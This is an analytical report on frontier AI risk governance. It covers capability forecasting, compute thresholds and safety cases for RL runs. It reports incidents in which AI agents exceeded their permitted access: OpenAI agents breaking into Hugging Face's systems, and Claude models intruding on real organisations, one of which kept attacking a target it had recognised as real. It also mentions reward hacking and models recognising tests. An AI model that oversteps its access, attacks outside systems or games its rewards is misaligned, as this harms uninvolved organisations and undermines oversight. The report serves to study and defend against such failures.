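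The direct damage was small compared with the access the agents had gained. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. According to a later company timeline, quoted by the security expert Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark or a similar one. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Schneier compared the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet, and asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. A malicious attacker with the same access might have tried to alter models that other companies download.

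OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs. It concluded that its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of its models' abilities, including during research. It paused some RL training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, but said the new safeguards were not a reaction to this incident alone, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

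OpenAI (2026) stated in an update to its first disclosure that it had never intended to release the prototype, so a release check would not have helped. The prototype was dangerous partly because it ran without the instructions and software of the public product. OpenAI found that running a model with them can reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, so a check under customer conditions might even have been reassuring.

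Other companies soon found problems in their own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The models did not have to escape from the test machines, which had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs tests for AI companies. The instructions said there was no internet access. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted successfully had not noticed the intrusions. Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta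 model had also exploited a security weakness after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access.

Anthropic regards its own cases mainly as operational failures, and the evidence largely supports that. The models had been told they were in a simulation, although one kept attacking after it had recognised that its target was real. But the harm to an outside organisation is the same whether a model breaks out of a test environment or someone leaves the environment open. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is rare for a single test, but at that rate a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests would expect several such cases.

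### METR's case for covering the whole life cycle

In January 2025, eighteen months before the Hugging Face attack, METR argued that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can endanger people who have nothing to do with the company, even if the company only possesses it or uses it in-house. METR therefore compared AI developers to researchers studying dangerous pathogens, who must take strict precautions long before anyone uses the results.

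The argument is also about consent, because a company that develops a model in secret and announces it only at release exposes the public to a risk that people did not know about and could not question. METR believes that people have a right to know what is coming so that they can prepare. Its example is an image generator without safeguards that makes convincing photographs of any scene. People are harder to deceive with such images if they know the model exists, because they can be suspicious of what they see.

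METR recommends that companies secure model weights against theft before developing more powerful models, and monitor internal use, which can expose both malicious staff and misbehaving models. It also recommends that they forecast what future models will be able to do, avoid building any that their safeguards cannot handle, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. METR wants companies to protect whistleblowers and disclose how they decide whether to build larger models, but it accepts that they cannot disclose everything, because secrecy gives some protection against theft. The Mythos case supports this, since leaked details helped the outsiders find the model.

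The events of 2026 support METR's general claim but show a weakness in its minimum standard. Only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype, so a rule requiring tests before widespread internal use might never have applied to it. The misbehaviour also began during training, and the attack took place during a test of dangerous abilities. More early testing may increase the danger if the company doesn't secure the test environment. METR's advice on internal monitoring would have been more useful here than its advice on earlier tests.

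The article from the Centre for Future Generations goes further than METR, arguing that governments should decide which systems are too risky to develop and require guarantees of safety before development starts. That would cover all four routes, including theft, since nobody can steal a model that does not exist. But regulators would have to know what a model will be able to do before anyone has built it.

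### The case for concentrating on release

Release exposes a model to far more people, including far more who want to misuse it. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to plan a mass killing. A product with 100 million users would have about 100 such users, while a company with 5,000 employees would probably have no such employees. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers or the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. If a company can do only one thorough assessment, this is a good reason to do it at release.

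The number of people who can use a model matters most for misuse by insiders, because a company has few employees and can vet them. It matters less for theft, since a single thief can pass a copy to anyone. It is also a poor measure of the risk of harmful action by the model itself. In OpenAI's July experiments, only a few people were in charge of tens of thousands of agents, and the victim was a company that had not agreed to take part. The number of users has little bearing on the danger from a successor model, which depends on how much the current model helps a few hundred researchers.

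Public use also produces evidence that laboratory tests do not. The Centre for Future Generations, although it favours early regulation, gives two examples: Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after its launch, and people got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite thorough testing. If many problems appear only in public use, companies may learn more from a cautious release, with close monitoring and a way to withdraw the model, than from months of more testing.

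Evidence from real use is a good reason to keep monitoring models after release, but a weaker reason to wait until then to assess them. Experience with a released model can reveal bad tendencies in time to correct them in the next one, so it has some bearing on harmful action by models and on the building of successors. It does little to protect the weights of a model still in training. Customers also use models with safeguards on, so their experience may not show how the same models behave in a laboratory without safeguards. A company can collect some realistic evidence earlier by giving a few staff monitored access, as long as the model cannot affect people outside the company.

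Critics can also object that most experiments harm nobody, and that early rules written for the most dangerous ones can slow down all the others. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed each type of work separately. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and said the largest RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A small company or a university group might not have the resources for any of this.

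Much of that burden arose because OpenAI added safeguards after an accident and had to stop work to do it. A company can also limit the burden by applying strict rules only to its most capable models, as OpenAI does with its monitoring. Exempting research because its task looks harmless is harder to justify. The events that led to the Hugging Face attack began with a spreadsheet and a missing protein file, and a rule limited to hacking tests would have covered neither. The model's ability and the tools it can reach indicate the risk better than the subject of its task does. The objection that safeguards are burdensome applies to all four routes, but most strongly to limits on using a model to build its successor. Those limits slow research even when they work as intended, whereas good security against theft can leave most experiments unchanged.

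Safety researchers also have reason to worry about early restrictions. They need a powerful model to study how such a model deceives its monitors, and they have to turn off some of its safeguards to measure its full abilities. OpenAI also plans to use its models to search its own systems for weaknesses. During the attack on Hugging Face, staff asked commercial models to analyse the intruder's commands, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff ran an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines instead.

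Restrictions on internal use could therefore delay some of the work that makes later models safer. This concern applies mainly to rules against harmful action by models and limits on building successors, since both restrict what researchers may do with a model. It does not justify protecting the weights poorly or letting staff use a model without logs. A company can give safety researchers priority within a secure environment, as OpenAI did when it moved safety and alignment work to its new research systems first. But it should not exempt them from the security rules, because the attack on Hugging Face arose from a safety evaluation. Drawing on its own incidents, Anthropic now argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models.

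## Forecasting a model's abilities before it is trained

A company that wants its security ready before the first dangerous checkpoint exists has to estimate a model's abilities before training it. Staff usually do this in steps. They use the planned computing power and data to predict the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They then use the loss to predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and use those scores to judge whether the model might, for instance, help someone attack an electricity grid. Researchers can predict loss fairly well, but each later step carries forward the earlier errors and adds new ones. The forecast is therefore least reliable for dangerous abilities, the ones it is meant to predict.

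### From compute to loss

Researchers train a series of small models, record their losses and fit a curve, called a scaling law, which they then extend to a larger model. The usual form is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every next word. A sets how much loss is added by having too few parameters, and B sets how much is added by having too little data. The exponents α and β set how fast those added losses shrink as N and D grow.

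Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less data. As the budget grows, the loss penalties for limited model size and limited data shrink at the same rate, provided compute is split optimally between the two. L − E is then proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), a result that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives in slightly different symbols. If α and β are both 0.3, which is close to published values, the exponent is −0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above E, and a hundred times removes about half.

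Companies often express loss as *perplexity*. At each token, the model assigns a probability q to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log q. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

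*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. But in the paper's own experiments, the laws appear even in models with a few million parameters if tuning is rigorous, though researchers must extrapolate them with care. The constants hold only for one way of training, so a company that changes its data or the design of its model has to fit the curve again.

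OpenAI published its own history of this measure in November 2026, written by its chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pre-training as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, for a very large body of data, and proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models got below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

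Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from the loss of OpenAI's o3 model, about 0.90, to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate and takes about eleven months at the new one.

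Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart as confirming that pre-training still brings gains. The cause of the bend is less clear. gw (2026), in the online post *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once and used spare computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes two possible measurement problems, but still doubts that the bend is an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the numbers, and it acknowledges that its test sample is small. If gw is right, OpenAI's staff could have foreseen much of the drop from their small experiments, while anyone who extended the line by date would have missed it.

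### From loss to benchmark scores

Models with the same pre-training loss tend to get similar scores on a task, even if they differ in size or amount of training data, so loss is a natural basis for forecasts. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives the best case for this relationship as y = a·e^(cx) + b, where y is the score on a task, x is the perplexity on a chosen sample of text, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to smaller models.

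However, when they returned to 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) followed such a curve. On some of the others, scores fell or changed direction as models improved. Other tasks were too noisy to show a pattern or had no trend. A few showed what the researchers call "breakthrough" scaling, a sharp rise that is hard to extrapolate from earlier results.

Forecasts also depend on the text used to measure perplexity. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one of two web collections seemed to improve faster than models trained on the other when the researchers measured perplexity on ordinary web text, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code. OpenAI's published history uses only code from its own codebase, so it may be a better guide to programming than to biology. Small differences in set-up can also change a trend. Scores on a test of common sense rose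 and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used existing data, some of it from models with at most a billion parameters, and they accept that better methods may make forecasts more stable.

Part of the problem is that perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its correctness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model does not always have the better perplexity. For example, on a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 60% has a first choice that is always correct and an average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.51. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth gets one question in ten wrong, but its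 average loss is lower, at 0.10.

Forecasts are more accurate when the target model's training compute is closer to that of the models used to make the forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts by "backtesting", which meant fitting a curve to models trained with less compute and comparing its prediction with the real result for the model trained with the most. On the benchmark studied, the forecasts were useful if the fitted models included some within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. Developers rarely increase compute more than 100-fold from one model to the next, so the gap in compute alone need not rule out a useful forecast.

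Even a useful forecast can be off by enough to matter. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines how well early results predict accuracy after about 18 times more computation. One of its fits, which uses only the loss on a standard web collection, has a root-mean-square error of 0.13, a typical miss of about 13 percentage points. In the earlier invented example of a model trying to break into twenty mock grid networks, an error of that size would be 2.6 networks, about half the distance between the warning level of five and the threshold of ten.

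### From scores to dangerous abilities

Most benchmarks consist of short questions with known answers, whereas a real attack requires many steps in a row. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to break into a network. If it completes each step half the time, it succeeds in about one attempt in 1,000. At 70% per step it succeeds in about 3% of attempts, and at 90% in about 35%. The reliability of each step can improve smoothly while the success rate of the whole attack stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Forecasters cannot fit a trend to smaller models that all score zero on the full attack, so it is better to forecast the individual steps. Lourie and colleagues note that a finer measure can turn an apparent jump into a trend, but that some jumps remain.

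Repeated attempts complicate the forecast further. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 100 independent tries more than 99% of the time. This matters mainly when an attacker can fail and try again without getting caught.

The danger also depends on the person using the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Nobody can run this test on a model that does not exist yet, so a forecaster has to run it with older models, see how the benefit to novices has grown with benchmark scores, and assume that the relationship will hold for the next model. Such trials are slow and expensive, so forecasters have few data points to extrapolate from.

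OpenAI's perplexity history illustrates how little one can learn about a model's abilities from its loss alone. Pachocki reported afterwards that groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, but its prediction does not specify them. A security team would need to know whether they include, for example, breaking into power grids.

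### What reinforcement learning and tools change

A forecast based on pre-training also leaves out later changes to the model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can change task scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute.

OpenAI's o3 is an even clearer example than o1. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on the capability index, compared with GPT-4o's 127, and that much of the gain came from RL. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either, at about 0.876, yet oaoage gives its score as 137. Ranking these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

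These scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's models up to early 2026 gained about 13.6 points a year, according to company figures quoted in the online analysis *Over eight months of progress in two*. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal more than a year and a half of progress.

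Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A forecast based on pre-training loss alone would have suggested that OpenAI was making almost no progress.

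Predictions that extend the capability index itself avoid that mistake but can miss the arrival of a new method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the index in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and RL. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the online commentator nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If so, an industry average would have been wrong for Anthropic in both periods, and a forecaster needs a separate trend for each company and must know which methods each has already adopted.

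METR has suggested that loss and capability scores diverge because models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token. A hard problem may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a model that has learned to notice its mistakes along the way makes better use of those tokens.

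The amount of reasoning also depends on how much computing power the user pays for. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that companies often plot the gains from more reasoning on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost. Such a chart makes it hard to tell whether a gain came from a better method or just more computing power. A forecast therefore has to specify the budget for each task as well as the model, since a wealthy attacker may spend much more than the company spent on its tests.

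Tools can raise a model's abilities without further training. A model that can run code, search the web and check its results can finish tasks it would fail at in a plain conversation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained a similar advantage when they built a message board and shared what they had learned. A company can plan for the tools it intends to provide, but a forecast made months in advance will miss tools that staff invent later or that agents build for themselves.

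### Testing again as compute grows

Because forecasts go wrong, the early safety frameworks called for new tests whenever *effective compute* had grown by a set factor. Effective compute is the amount of computation the old training method would have needed to reach the new result. Under the scaling law above, with an exponent of −0.15, a better method that cuts the loss above E by 10% with the same amount of computation counts as a doubling of effective compute, and a 20% cut counts as more than a fourfold increase. A small error in measuring the loss or estimating E can therefore decide whether a test is due.

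OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests after a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's called for them after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for them after a sixfold increase. To compare the rules, suppose a company trains a new model six months after its last one, using four times as much computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. Over six months, efficiency would grow by the square root of 6, or about 2.45 times, so effective compute would grow by 4 × 2.45, or about 9.8 times.

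| Rule | When tests fall due | Number of tests | Growth after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | At 2, 4 and 8 times | 3 | 1.2 times |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | At 4 times | 1 | 2.4 times |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | At 6 times | 1 | 1.6 times |

In this example, the fourfold rule leaves more growth untested than the sixfold rule only because of where the model happens to finish. In the worst case, a model can grow by almost the rule's full factor between tests, so the twofold rule is the safest but requires the most tests. If staff counted only raw computation and ignored better algorithms, they would run two tests under the twofold rule, one under the fourfold rule and none under the sixfold rule.

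Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind also called for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In this example, that timer would fall due twice.

All three rules were soon changed or dropped. OpenAI dropped its trigger in 2025. Anthropic kept the fourfold step in version 2 of its policy but lengthened the timer from three months to six. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version replaced the sixfold step with a promise to test its most powerful models "regularly". Outsiders could easily understand a numerical threshold but could not check it, because only the company knew how much its algorithms had improved. A promise to test regularly is even harder to check, and it gives staff no fixed point at which a run must wait for results.

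There were reasonable grounds for moving away from these rules. Effective compute calculated from pre-training loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A company could use a capability index instead, but it would have to test the model to find out whether further testing was due. That is workable if the index comes from cheap automatic tests and is used to trigger a slow, expensive one, such as a trial with novices.

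### Thresholds based on computation alone

Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on raw computation, without adjusting for better algorithms. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵. Such thresholds are useful before training because a company already knows how much computation it plans to use and can report it without building a test. A regulator can compare the figure with the company's hardware.

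In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that people often overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The total includes RL and other post-training, as backslashN noted in an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

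On these figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold. Someone replying to backslashN cautions that "most" allows for exceptions, and guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. If so, the law would still cover Anthropic. But a smaller company that built only models like Anthropic's others could match the frontier models of a few months earlier without crossing the threshold.

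The gap will widen if algorithms keep improving. At a sixfold gain each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ after about fifteen months. According to the discussion under backslashN, a pause under international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters could not last as long, because a secret project would need less hardware than the designers of those agreements had assumed.

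Lowering the threshold brings in more developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations was about 100 times below the level of leading models and could impose costs on smaller companies. Anthropic's disclosure weakens the comparison, because many of Anthropic's models must lie within a factor of ten of that cutoff or below it. The concern about cost is still fair. As training becomes cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will exceed any fixed threshold, while models with abilities that once required 10²⁶ operations will fall below it.

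Training compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine than for proving that a model is dangerous or safe. A regulator could require a short capability test for models above a low compute threshold and reserve the most demanding duties for those that do well on it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the total compute a company controls may indicate how fast it can progress, even when the size of a single training run does not.

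### Time horizons and the record of forecasts

METR bases its forecasts on models' results on tasks instead of on computation. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on mostly software tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's 2025 estimate of the doubling time was about seven months.

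The forecasts from those two rates soon diverge. After six months, a 27-hour horizon becomes 27 × 2^(6/3.6), or about 86 hours, at the faster rate and 27 × 2^(6/7), or about 49 hours, at the slower one. Suppose a company believes that an attack on a grid operator would take an expert 60 hours. Its models would reach that horizon in about four months at the faster rate and about eight at the slower one. That gap could determine whether the company has its security in place when the training run starts or finishes it halfway through.

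The slower rate, a doubling every seven months, has already underpredicted progress once. Starting from about an hour in March 2025, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR then measured. METR moved to new, harder tasks between the two measurements, so they are not strictly comparable, but the change of tasks alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Time horizons are also a poor guide to dangers outside software, and the 50% success rate used to define them is arbitrary. An attacker who can try repeatedly may be satisfied with a much lower one.

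Other forecasts have also underestimated progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, did worst, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts came closer, but their forecasts were still too low. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

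Company leaders were the exception in expecting slightly too much. They have a commercial reason to be optimistic, but they also see results that outsiders don't. Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the last scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A forecaster who had seen that result would already know a good deal about the next release.

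Forecasts made with inside information still have errors. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models, which is within the usual variation, but Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it. The trend rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview reached its score roughly five months early. OpenAI also underestimated the prototype that later attacked Hugging Face.

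### Safety margins and false alarms

A company can allow for these errors by acting before the forecast reaches the dangerous level. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, equals about a year of algorithmic progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, if the company adds no computation. A wider buffer catches more of the models that turn out stronger than expected, but it also makes the company prepare for many that never become dangerous.

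The grid example shows the size of the trade-off. The dangerous level is ten networks, and the typical forecast error, as calculated above, is 2.6 networks. We assume that errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be high as low.

| Forecast for the new model | Chance that it breaks into ten or more | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 networks | 3% | About 36 |
| 7 networks | 12% | About 7 |
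| 9 networks | 35% | About 2 |
| 10 networks | 50% | 1 |

If the company prepares only when the forecast reaches ten, about one in three models with a forecast of nine will catch it unprepared. If it prepares at five, it will miss very few dangerous models, but most alarms at that level will be false. Whether the false alarms are worthwhile depends on how the cost of preparing compares with the cost of being unprepared. If preparing costs $10 million and being unprepared for a dangerous model costs $400 million on average, preparing pays whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2.5%, as it does at a forecast of five.

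The bell curve assumes that forecasts are right on average. If they are two networks too low on average, a forecast of five carries the 12% risk that the table shows for seven. Recent experience suggests that forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, although a company that corrects for this could forecast too high if progress slows. A new method such as RL can also cause an error much larger than any in the past data, and a margin based on ordinary errors would not cover it.

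How much a company loses from a false alarm also depends on how it responds. Better security for the weights will protect later models even if the next one proves harmless, so the company loses little by building it early. Halting a training run leaves expensive chips idle and delays the product, with much less benefit if the alarm was false. It therefore makes sense to set a wide margin for preparing safeguards and a narrower one for halting a run, since by then staff can test an actual checkpoint instead of relying on the forecast alone.

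## The safety argument for starting or continuing a training run

Suppose a company forecasts that its next model will break into ten of the twenty mock grid networks. To decide whether to train it, staff have to estimate how much harm it could do under their current security and compare that with the harm they are prepared to risk. Companies in other dangerous industries set out this kind of reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough in a specific setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare something similar before continuing any frontier RL run.

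### From a score to an estimate of harm

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for getting from a model's abilities to a decision. It comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that also scored the companies' frameworks. Staff begin with a threat scenario, a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to harm. Nuclear and aviation engineers build such accounts by working forward from a fault, using an event tree, or back from an accident to its possible causes, using a fault tree. For the grid model, one scenario might be that criminals steal a checkpoint and use it to attack grid operators, some attacks succeed because of the model's help, and each success causes a costly blackout.

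A model's risk includes only the attacks that succeed because of it, since others would succeed anyway. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), mostly from Amazon, asked people with little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only public tools such as a search engine, some used a model from the start, and others made a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, although some of the model's instructions rated as highly as an expert's in all four areas. Judging the model by the quality of its instructions would therefore have suggested a danger in all four.

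Such results soon go out of date. As Gupta and colleagues note, an earlier RAND trial found that models from summer 2023 made no significant difference to plans for biological attacks, which is weak evidence about 2026 models. The choice of comparison is also open to dispute. If "public tools" include rival companies' models, each new model adds little, and every company could conclude that its own model is harmless while the total danger keeps growing. Comparing a model with ordinary internet search avoids this problem but may credit the model with help that attackers could get elsewhere.

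Staff then multiply the likelihood of harm by its severity and compare the result with a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk the company has promised not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state the tolerance as an amount of damage per year. If staff cannot put a figure on the damage, they can describe an outcome and limit its probability, for example by allowing at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. US aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The regulator sets that limit, and Campos and colleagues think governments should set the limit for AI too. They found no AI developer that stated a tolerance in these terms. A company that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one in practice whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough, but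 outsiders cannot tell what it is.

A hypothetical calculation shows how uncertain the result can be. Given the forecast score of ten, a panel of security experts estimates that criminals would succeed in 14% of their attacks with the model and 5% without it, an increase of nine percentage points. The company's staff estimate the other factors and are 90% sure that each true value lies between a third of their central estimate and three times that estimate.

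| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that criminals steal the weights in a given year | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Attacks the thieves then make on grid operators | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Chance of success that the model adds to each attack | 3 points | 9 points | 27 points |
| Damage from each successful attack | $100 million | $300 million | $900 million |
| Expected damage per year | $30,000 | $2.4 million | $197 million |

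Multiplying the central figures gives 0.03 × 3 × 0.09 × $300 million, or about $2.4 million a year. Each factor varies ninefold from low to high, so the highest product is more than 6,000 times the lowest, but the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is about $270,000 to $22 million. The product's average is about $5.9 million, well above the central figure, because the true value can be at most $2.4 million lower than that figure but tens of millions higher.

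If the company's tolerance for this scenario is $5 million a year, the central estimate is below the limit and the average is above it, so a safety case would support the run if it used only the central estimate but not if it used the average. Better security could bring the average below the limit too. Cutting the chance of theft from 3% to 1% would lower the average to about $2 million and the probability that the expected damage exceeds the limit from about 29% to 9%. These figures would be too optimistic if the errors had a common cause, for instance if staff who underestimated the model's skill also underestimated how many attacks it would make possible.

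Campos and colleagues turn such calculations into the kind of paired thresholds that SaferAI looked for in the companies' frameworks. For the grid model, the "key risk indicator" might be the number of mock networks it enters, and the "key control indicator" might be the share of simulated thefts that the security team stops. Once the company has decided how much risk it will tolerate, each level of the risk indicator implies a minimum level for the control indicator. If the company cannot reach that minimum, it must pause development. Few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so in practice a company may have to limit the model's abilities instead.

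Multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't work when the worst outcome has no upper limit. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite, which would rule out every run. British safety regulation deals with this through the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This gives a company a reason to improve its safeguards even when the risk is already below its tolerance. But without a regulator, the company that wants to train the model would also judge what counts as disproportionate.

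Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run. Staff can write the scenarios, set the tolerance and thresholds, and use forecasts to work out which safeguards they will need. During the run and the weeks before release, they then only need to measure the risk indicators and do open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. For example, once models could read very long prompts, a user could supply dangerous material directly, so a model might help with a weapon even if its training had taught it nothing relevant. A company that discovers such a danger halfway through a run has to revise the scenario as well as the score.

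### OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the training team would write a document arguing that a frontier RL run is safe before starting or continuing it. The document should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜.

Under alignment training, the team explains how it will avoid teaching the model to misbehave. Automated tools and human reviewers check the training data, and staff adjust the graders, which score the model's attempts at tasks. Agents look for and repair tasks that allow *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.

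The part on containment covers the sandboxes and the computing infrastructure beneath them. Red teams continually attack both, and staff fix the weaknesses the teams find. The company also keeps tamper-proof records of everything agents do in RL training, evaluations and internal deployment. For monitoring, the team has to show that its systems catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour, and that someone must respond to priority alerts by a deadline. All three parts address failures behind the Hugging Face attack, from the faulty rewards in training to the missing monitoring.

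Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report on both. The training team has to respond, so before reviewers decide, they see the strongest objections that a well-informed colleague could find and the team's answers. In the invented calculation, a dissenter might point out that the team reported $2.4 million when the average was $5.9 million.

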